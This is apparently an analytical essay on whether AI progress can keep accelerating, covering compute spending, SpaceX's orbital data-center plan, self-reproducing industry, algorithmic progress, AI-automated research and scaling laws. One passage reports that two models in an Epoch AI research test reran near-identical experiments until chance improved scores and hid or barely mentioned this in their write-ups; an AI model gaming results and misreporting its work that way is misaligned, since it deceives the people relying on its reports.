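There is less evidence that data or delays between chips have slowed growth. Reasoning models learn partly from their own attempts at problems that a program can check, which is a form of the synthetic data that Epoch AI excluded. Epoch AI suggested that linking more chips closely would reduce delays, and Nvidia now sells racks that link 72 chips instead of eight. Even by the lowest estimate, delays would allow a training run 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

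### Spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy

The 2024 study did not examine in detail whether companies would be willing to pay for all this. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in that year's third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building at the same pace. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

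The money is not necessarily about to run out. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. At 1.4% of GDP, US computing investment comes to roughly $440 billion a year, while world output is about $120 trillion. Suppose that investment grows 1.7-fold a year, the rate that chip sales imply, and that world output grows by 5% a year before inflation is taken out. The two become equal after

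ln(120,000 / 440) / ln(1.7 / 1.05) ≈ 11.6 years

The cost of a single frontier training run would reach that level sooner, because it has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The table starts from an assumed cost of $1 billion per run today.

| Spending | Growth per year | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computing investment | 1.7× | 2.1 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
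| One frontier training run | 3.5× | 5.9 | 7.8 | 9.7 |

These two trends cannot both continue to the end of the table, because after about eight and a half years one training run would cost more than all US computing investment that year.

Investment in compute will stop growing faster than the economy well before it takes up all economic output. If it settled at a fixed share of output, it would grow only as fast as the economy. With 5% economic growth and chips that deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, the compute sold would then grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about 19. This slowdown is likely within a decade unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

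### SpaceX's plan

SpaceX hopes to avoid the shortage of power and building sites by putting data centers in orbit. When the company bought Musk's AI firm, xAI, in February 2026, he said that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity each year (Satellite Markets, *SpaceX Acquies xAI*, 2026). He saw a path from there to a terawatt a year, and estimated that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute.

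By his figures, the world launched only about 3,000 tons in 2025, so the plan requires more than 300 times as much. He expects Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, to carry 200 tons per flight. A million tons would then take 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day, and a terawatt a year would take one flight every ten and a half minutes. The rocket is not yet that dependable. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) mentions a flight on which the launch tower caught the returning ship, but the booster had exploded the day before.

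SpaceX applied to the FCC for a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Lasers would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, the company's communications network. SpaceX also asked the agency to waive the usual deployment deadlines and the bond that backs them.

The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. SpaceX will lose its license unless it has a satellite operating by November 2033, and the approval only covers altitudes up to 1,002 kilometers, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The company has until 2040 to launch all million satellites, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. SpaceX aims to launch the first in the last quarter of 2027, according to Inc. Russia. On December 1, Nvidia announced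 a computing platform for the satellites. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, describes it as potentially available to other spacecraft.

The satellites other companies have launched so far are tiny by comparison. Google's test satellite, launched in October, carries four AI chips and has 1,000 watts of solar power. SpaceX's first design, AI1, would have 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, about what 70 H100s need on the ground. The million satellites covered by the license would therefore provide 120 gigawatts. That is little more than a year of launches at Musk's initial target of 100 gigawatts a year, and about six weeks at a terawatt a year.

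### Would it work, and would it be cheaper?

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI computing, which limits how much SpaceX could save by going to orbit. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that US data centers paid 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a kilowatt used continuously for five years costs about $3,800, compared with $17,000 for the H100s that use it. Even at Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton, each kilowatt in orbit would need 10 kilograms of satellite. To break even on electricity alone, SpaceX would have to launch satellites for less than $380 per kilogram, even if the solar panels and radiators were free. Falcon 9 customers now pay around ten times that. Savings on land and buildings would raise the break-even price somewhat, but the economic case still depends on Starship making launches far cheaper.

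Independent experts told CNBC that cooling is an unsolved problem, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. There is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite must radiate it. AI1 has 110 square meters of double-sided radiator. To give off 120 kilowatts, it must radiate about 545 watts per square meter of surface, counting both sides. By the σT⁴ rule, that takes a temperature of about 313 kelvin, or 40°C, if the surface radiates perfectly and absorbs no heat from elsewhere. Liquid-cooled chips can work with radiators at about that temperature, so physics doesn't rule out the design. The challenge is to build enough radiator area at a low enough weight. A terawatt of computing would need more than 900 square kilometers of these panels, slightly more than the area of Berlin.

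The short useful life of chips is a stronger objection. Data centers on the ground replace their equipment every few years, and the experts point out that each replacement in orbit would need a launch. Musk promises capacity with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs", but a satellite that nobody maintains still becomes obsolete. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, chips bought five years from now will do about seven times as much for the same money. An operator on the ground can install them in the same building with the same power supply, while SpaceX would have to discard working solar panels and radiators along with the old chips. New Atlas notes that a modular design would let the company adopt new chips quickly, though this would presumably help only with satellites it has not yet launched.

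Orbit may also suit answering users' questions better than training large models. One satellite could answer questions on its own, but a large training run would have to spread across thousands of them. Delay would not necessarily prevent this. Epoch AI calculated that data centers spread across the United States could complete 240 million updates to a model in 300 days, even if they took 110 milliseconds to synchronize after each one. But the satellites would also have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Epoch AI's forecast for distributed training assumed 4 to 20 petabits per second between each pair of data centers, while SpaceX describes its entire laser network only as having "petabit" capacity.

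### Debris

Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application. The astronomers, unlike Amazon and Viasat, have no competing satellite business to protect. Critics worried about collisions, which at worst could lead to Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from each collision causes more.

SpaceX calculated in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It drew a tube one kilometer wide around each orbit in a sample layout and added up the volumes. The arithmetic is right, but the result is a poor measure of collision risk, because a dead satellite or piece of debris at these altitudes crosses many of the tubes on every orbit, at several kilometers per second. Each of the most crowded orbits would hold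 more than 11,000 satellites, only about four kilometers apart.

SpaceX's safety record is a better argument. In March 2026 it operated more than 10,000 satellites and reported only one inactive satellite in orbit. It also promised to check new satellites at low altitude, where a dead one falls back fairly soon, before raising them to their working orbits. But half the satellites in its sample layout would orbit at roughly 950 to 1,000 kilometers, where a dead satellite can remain for centuries. The company said it would finish its detailed collision analysis after choosing the design and altitudes, so the main evidence for now is its record with smaller satellites in lower orbits.

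A million satellites that each lasted five years would also mean about 550 re-entries a day. SpaceX acknowledges that scientists don't fully know how re-entries affect the atmosphere. It plans to start with far fewer satellites and monitor the results before expanding.

### From a terawatt a year to a star

If humanity added satellites at a constant 1 terawatt a year, and none wore out, matching the Sun's output would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ years, nearly 30,000 times the age of the universe. But if satellites last five years, every launch after the fifth year replaces an old one, and the fleet levels off at 5 terawatts, about a quarter of humanity's present energy use.

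To go further, Musk proposes building satellites on the Moon. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's regulatory filings describe factories that would extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from lunar dust, and an electromagnetic launcher that would throw finished satellites into space. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes Musk's estimate that this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". At 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years, even if no satellite ever wore out. In Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk’s companies plan to build AI data centres, in space*, Musk gives the example of harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy, which would still take 380,000 years at the same rate.

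The lunar plan also relies on chips from Earth. If each chip used as much power as an H100, the factories would need about 300 billion chips a year to add 500 terawatts. That is more than 700 times the highest estimate in Epoch AI's 2024 study of how many chips will be available for training in 2030. Moving data centers into space makes more energy available but does not increase the supply of chips or memory.

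If an industry used 1 terawatt and doubled its power use every year, in about 48 years it would use as much power as the Sun emits. To keep doubling, it would have to build more of everything it uses, including mines, power plants, chip factories and the machines that build them.

### Industry that reproduces itself

Today, the number of workers limits how quickly industry can expand. Factories can make robots much faster than people can raise and train new workers. If robots could do all the physical work, they could build factories that made more robots, and output could grow exponentially without any more human labor. Researchers at Forethought call this an "industrial explosion".

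*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and eventually factories build things atom by atom. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from Forethought, estimates that robot factories using today's physical technology could double about once a year, and that growth would speed up as the technology improved. The essay suggests the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for industry that doubles every week.

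Taken literally, these estimates imply a very short explosion. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings in the number of robots, and the first five take five years, then the next five take two and a half years and the five after that take 15 months. The total time never exceeds ten years, however many doublings follow. If the growth rate instead doubles after every doubling, and the first still takes a year, the total never exceeds two years. Since nobody can make infinitely many robots, something has to stop the acceleration.

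On the slower assumption, the number of robots would have to grow almost 400-million-fold before the doubling time fell to a week. One million robots would become about 380 trillion, or more than 45,000 for every person alive. Weekly doubling would therefore require much faster improvement or much smaller machines.

Energy could also limit the speed of growth. One reader of the essay objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself until its panels have supplied enough energy to build the copy. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all that energy goes into new panels, their number doubles every ln 2 years, or about eight months. Growth is slower if some of the energy goes into building robots and factories. For the number of panels to double every week, each panel would have to generate that much energy in ten days or less.

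Robot production is currently growing much more slowly than in Forethought's estimates. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found an average doubling time of about three years across five kinds of robot. Production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but it reached only about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, takes about eight years to double.

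A surge in demand could speed this up. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter-plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, a doubling every eight months. Yearly doubling is therefore possible for a single product, at least for a few years. But wartime manufacturers converted existing car factories and used existing mines, steelworks and power stations. A self-reproducing industry would need to double all of these too.

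Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think that making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly feasible, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their figures mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots, which would matter more later, so they don't refute Forethought's, but they do suggest that the explosion would start slowly.

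If industry has to make all its own parts, it can grow only as fast as the part whose production expands most slowly. Chips are a likely candidate. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, expanded its production of silicon wafers by only 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, a rate that doubles production every nine years. The table shows how long capacity would take to grow from 1 terawatt to the Sun's total output at various doubling times.

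| Doubling time | Basis | Years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Forethought's fastest case | 0.9 |
| 1 year | Forethought's initial estimate | 48 |
| 3 years | Average for robot production today | 145 |
| 9 years | TSMC's wafer production, 2014 to 2023 | 440 |

The first row is unrealistic if only because spacecraft take months to travel between planets. Yearly doubling also could not last long on Earth. If humanity's total energy use doubled every year, waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable in about ten years, so most of the growth would have to happen in space.

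Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth. If people eventually do, growth at the slowest rate in the table would still reach the Sun's output in less than five centuries, provided the machines could make every essential part themselves. If they depended on chips from Earth, as SpaceX's lunar factories would, they could expand only as fast as Earth could supply the chips.

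## Will better algorithms run out?

Better software raises effective compute without any new chips, power plants or rockets. Once someone finds an improvement, a company can copy it onto every machine it owns at almost no cost. Software could therefore keep AI improving for a while after hardware growth slowed. Software progress might even accelerate, because AI systems now do some of the research behind it. How long this could last depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how far today's software is from the best possible.

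### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Few models perform exactly alike, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), fitted a formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It related each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months. Over a decade, efficiency would grow 380-fold at the slow end of that range and 17-million-fold at the fast end.

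Those data end before reasoning models arrived. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a wider set of tests and found higher but broadly consistent rates. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Berg found that, on at least some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models.

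The usual method treats better software as a multiplier that helps models of all sizes equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 trend implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main inventions of that period from small models, they could explain a gain of less than tenfold, and other inventions in the literature added a further factor of less than ten. Most of the missing improvement appeared only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, grew with compute. By including such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 7,000-fold.

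A little algebra shows how this happens. Suppose that with compute C the old design's error falls as C⁻ᵃ and the new one's as C⁻ᵇ, where b is larger than a. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the new design's advantage grows as

C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.6. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶ FLOP would multiply it by 25, even with no new algorithmic ideas.

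This makes it risky to extrapolate software and hardware separately. Training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 14-fold. If spending on chips levels off, training compute would grow more slowly, and so would software efficiency if much of its gain comes from using the same inventions at larger scale.

It also means small experiments can mislead. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* treats the contest as a record of progress in AI research. A training method called Muon cut the time by 21% in October 2024, and AI systems helped with four recent improvements. Nobody can be sure how much such a gain would help at the frontier until someone pays for a large training run.

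### When AI does the research

The standard model of AI improving itself depends mostly on one number, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort yields r doublings of software efficiency. While people do the research, effort grows about as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort would double too. Progress would then accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below.

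In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year. The last column gives the time for 40 doublings, or about 12 orders of magnitude, which is Forethought's estimate of how much software could improve.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Years for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
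| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 40 |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 2 years | 4.8 years | 5,400 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years | 1.1 trillion |

If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that their total time never exceeds 41 months, however many there are. When r is near 1, a small change in it greatly changes the total. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 raises the total from nine years to more than five thousand years.

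Nobody knows r nearly that precisely. Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of effort and results. Ho and Whitfill have argued, in a newsletter listed by Epoch AI, that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize, and that it needs experiments. They seem to be right. An r of 1.2 is a reasonable central guess, but it is weak evidence that the true value is above 1.

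The model also assumes that a million AI researchers achieve a million times as much as one. Phil Trammell argues in an Epoch AI report from July 2026 that our ability to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results could cap progress even after AI automates the work. If doubling the number of researchers increased useful effort by only 41%, r would halve, from 1.2 to 0.6. Estimates of r from human research already include some of this loss, but no human field has grown a thousandfold in a few months.

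Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. In one version of their model, extra researchers easily could. In another, which accounted for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need, more researchers were of little use without more compute, and vice versa. If the second version is right, a loop that runs on software alone would stall early.

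### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several industries. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, and they found a similar pattern in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

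The philosopher David Thorstad relies partly on this work in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem as human researchers, since each improvement would use up some of the easier ideas. He adds that a single step that is hard to improve can hold back all the others, and that large gains in hardware have often produced much smaller gains in what computers can do.

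The usual reply, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make in a 2025 paper for Forethought, is that r already takes diminishing returns into account. Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1, as happened with Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, progress would have accelerated even with these diminishing returns. But the same paper's figures for the whole US economy imply an r of only about 0.3, well into the range where progress fades.

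Bloom and colleagues' results show that r varies a lot between fields, but nobody has shown which field AI software resembles, so the results don't settle the matter for AI. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, no matter how quickly AI did the rest.

### The evidence from 2026

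In November 2026 METR published the closest outside look so far at a company that uses AI to build AI. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

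The main publishable number is that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so progress from software must have become more than 1.9 times as fast. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from compute, and compute kept growing at its old pace, progress from everything else would have had to become 2.8 times as fast.

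The result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, by a different method. He argues that much larger training runs, like the one that produced Claude Mythos, usually bring a one-off jump. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, counters by citing the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

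METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thinks other causes played a large part when the speedup began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason, but without the evidence, the 80% remains an informed opinion. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in its filing to go public, that it has passed the point of making two years' progress in one.

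In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But if the Anthropic staff's reports are even roughly right, a large increase in effort has only doubled the pace of progress, which would suggest bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns.

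We also can't infer much about r from a doubling of the pace. In the feedback model, twice the effort immediately doubles the rate of progress whatever r is, and r determines how the rate changes after that. If r were 0.8, each doubling of efficiency would take 19% longer than the last, which we could easily miss in a year of noisy benchmark scores. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

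Other tests from 2026 examined whether AI can do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had to invent a new way to refine a trained language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen. In this method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

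OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI lowered this to 15% after correcting for inflated results and for how much the model's method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they hid this or barely mentioned it in their write-ups. Two newer models still did not fully match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

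This was only one task, compared against one human method, but other trials suggest the same. In two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. In an Anthropic experiment on getting a weak model to train a stronger one, nine copies of Claude recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The original experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so this may be another gain that depends on scale.

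These failures are compatible with METR's findings. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, while the runaway version of the model needs AI to supply nearly all the effort. AI's share could grow soon. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish early in 2026 but about a quarter by August, under human supervision. On a recurring test of how much a model can speed up a piece of training code, Anthropic's results rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Unlike choosing which research to pursue, though, speeding up code is a task whose results a program can check.

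### Why even a runaway loop ends

In the feedback model, r is constant, but it can't stay constant forever. Any task requires some minimum number of operations, and as software approaches that minimum, extra research achieves less and less. For a few tasks, mathematicians know roughly what the minimum is.

One is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Doing this directly for N samples takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer. For decades afterwards, nobody knew whether the remaining factor of log N was necessary.

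In November 2026 OpenAI proved roughly how many steps a Fourier transform of N samples needs in a linear circuit, the standard theoretical model, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that any such circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) steps, and that N(log N)^(½ + ε) steps are enough, where ε can be as small as one likes. The 1965 fast Fourier transform takes a constant times N log N steps. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best possible circuit would be only four or five times as efficient as the 1965 one, leaving aside constant factors, which might be large. With 10⁸⁰ samples, about one for every atom in the observable universe, the saving would still be only 16-fold.

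Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a second OpenAI result, also formalized in Lean. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids, and OpenAI proved that no method can bring the exponent below 9/4. Its paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each grid size, though the Lean proof does not cover that exact figure. For grids 10,000 numbers wide, that minimum would limit the saving over the schoolbook method to 2,000-fold, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. Developers might avoid the limit by accepting approximate answers or by designing AI that needs fewer multiplications.

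A limit that experts believe in but have not proved is much less reliable. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the mathematician David Harvey (2026) recalls that most researchers thought multiplying two n-digit numbers needed at least n log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes slightly fewer.

Nobody has proved how little computation learning can take, so Forethought estimated a minimum by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, based on a jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6, so software could improve by at least that factor.

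The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor quality, and evolution had to build brains that a body could grow and feed. Davidson and Houlden estimate the further room for improvement at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total range is then 9 to 15, and Forethought took the midpoint, 12.

Every step in this estimate is uncertain. The lifetime figure is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, but in a 2020 review of the evidence, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the brain's equivalent between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which could move the total by up to two orders of magnitude in either direction. The training figure matters as much. If a model as able as a person took only the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training run, the gap between AI and the brain would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. The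 estimate also leaves out the computation evolution needed to shape the brains people are born with. The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgment about learners that nobody has built. Twelve orders of magnitude is a usable working figure, but 6 or 18 would not be very surprising.

Even 12 orders of magnitude would not sustain a runaway loop for long. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line to zero over the 40 doublings. It would drop below 1 after fewer than seven doublings, when software was about 100 times as efficient as at the start. Progress would peak then, at only 1.5 times its original rate. If r started at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it would stay above 1 for 29 doublings. By then, a doubling time that began at one year would have shrunk to about 20 minutes. Training and testing a new model takes far longer than that, so something other than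 the supply of ideas would have slowed the loop first.

If software efficiency kept growing 2.8-fold a year without any feedback, it would use up 9 orders of magnitude of improvement in 20 years and 15 in 33 years. Light leaving the Earth today would reach only a few hundred of the galaxy's 100 billion stars in 33 years.

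## Would vastly more compute bring proportionately more capability?

Effective compute only counts operations and doesn't measure how much more an AI system could do with a million times as many. Researchers have compared the prediction error of language models with compute for years, so that is a natural place to start.

### How error falls with compute

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning and other methods then teach it to solve problems and answer requests. Researchers call the prediction error from pretraining the loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a passage, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that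 was always certain and right would have a loss of 0, while one that typically gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as a model gets more compute, data or parameters. For compute, a common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and researchers choose A and α to fit their data. E is a floor on the loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is reducible error, which more compute can remove.

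The exponent α is small. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss fell with about the 0.05 power of compute. At that rate, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible error by 11%, and halving it takes a million times as much. A galaxy of computers at Landauer's limit could perform about 35 orders of magnitude more operations than AI does today. If better software added another 5, effective compute would have grown by 40 orders of magnitude, and the reducible error would have fallen by a factor of

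10^(40 × 0.05) = 100

The 2020 formula had no floor, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included one, and its results imply an exponent of about 0.15. The table compares the two formulas.

| Increase in compute | Fall in reducible error, α = 0.05 | Fall in reducible error, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 OOMs | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 20 OOMs | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 40 OOMs | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

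Both formulas described the models of their time well, yet by the last row their predictions differ by a factor of 10,000. The longest trends in the 2020 study covered just over seven orders of magnitude, so extending them by another 40 is a very long extrapolation. Under either exponent, though, error falls far more slowly than compute grows.

### Steady progress from exponential inputs

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to a test score. If compute grows exponentially, the score rises in a straight line over time, and when compute grows more slowly, so does the score.

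Effective compute has grown about 14-fold, or 1.15 orders of magnitude, a year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If effective compute explains all of that rise, each order of magnitude adds about 12 points.

If spending on chips settled at a fixed share of the economy and compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, the index would rise by about 8 points a year, or about 2.5 if software also stopped improving. At 2.5 points a year, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which take 17 months at the current pace, would take eight years, even though progress had not hit a ceiling.

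Expansion into space would slow progress further. The resources an expanding civilization can reach grow at most with the cube of time, so each tenfold increase in the time since departure adds no more than three orders of magnitude, or 36 points. Going from year 100 to year 1,000 would bring no more progress than going from year 10 to year 100.

All this assumes that capability follows effective compute closely, which the evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt.

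### OpenAI's record of loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, links several levels of loss to what the models could do.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | What it could do |
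|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

On this measure, the difference between GPT-4 and a model that makes mathematical discoveries is seven percentage points. Such a small change can matter partly because probabilities multiply. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.15 per token makes the model e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely to produce exactly the right text. A small change in the average can also come from a large improvement on a few important tokens. If one token in a hundred settles a difficult choice, and the model's chance of getting it right rises from 5% to 37%, the average loss falls by only 0.02.

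A hundredfold cut in reducible error could therefore be a bigger change than it sounds. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but suppose it is 0.5. With an exponent of 0.05, forty more orders of magnitude of compute would take the loss from 0.76 to just above 0.50 and the typical probability from 47% to 60%. That is a larger rise than from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open problems. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. He may be right, but he also says that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so there is no formula for the size of the leaps.

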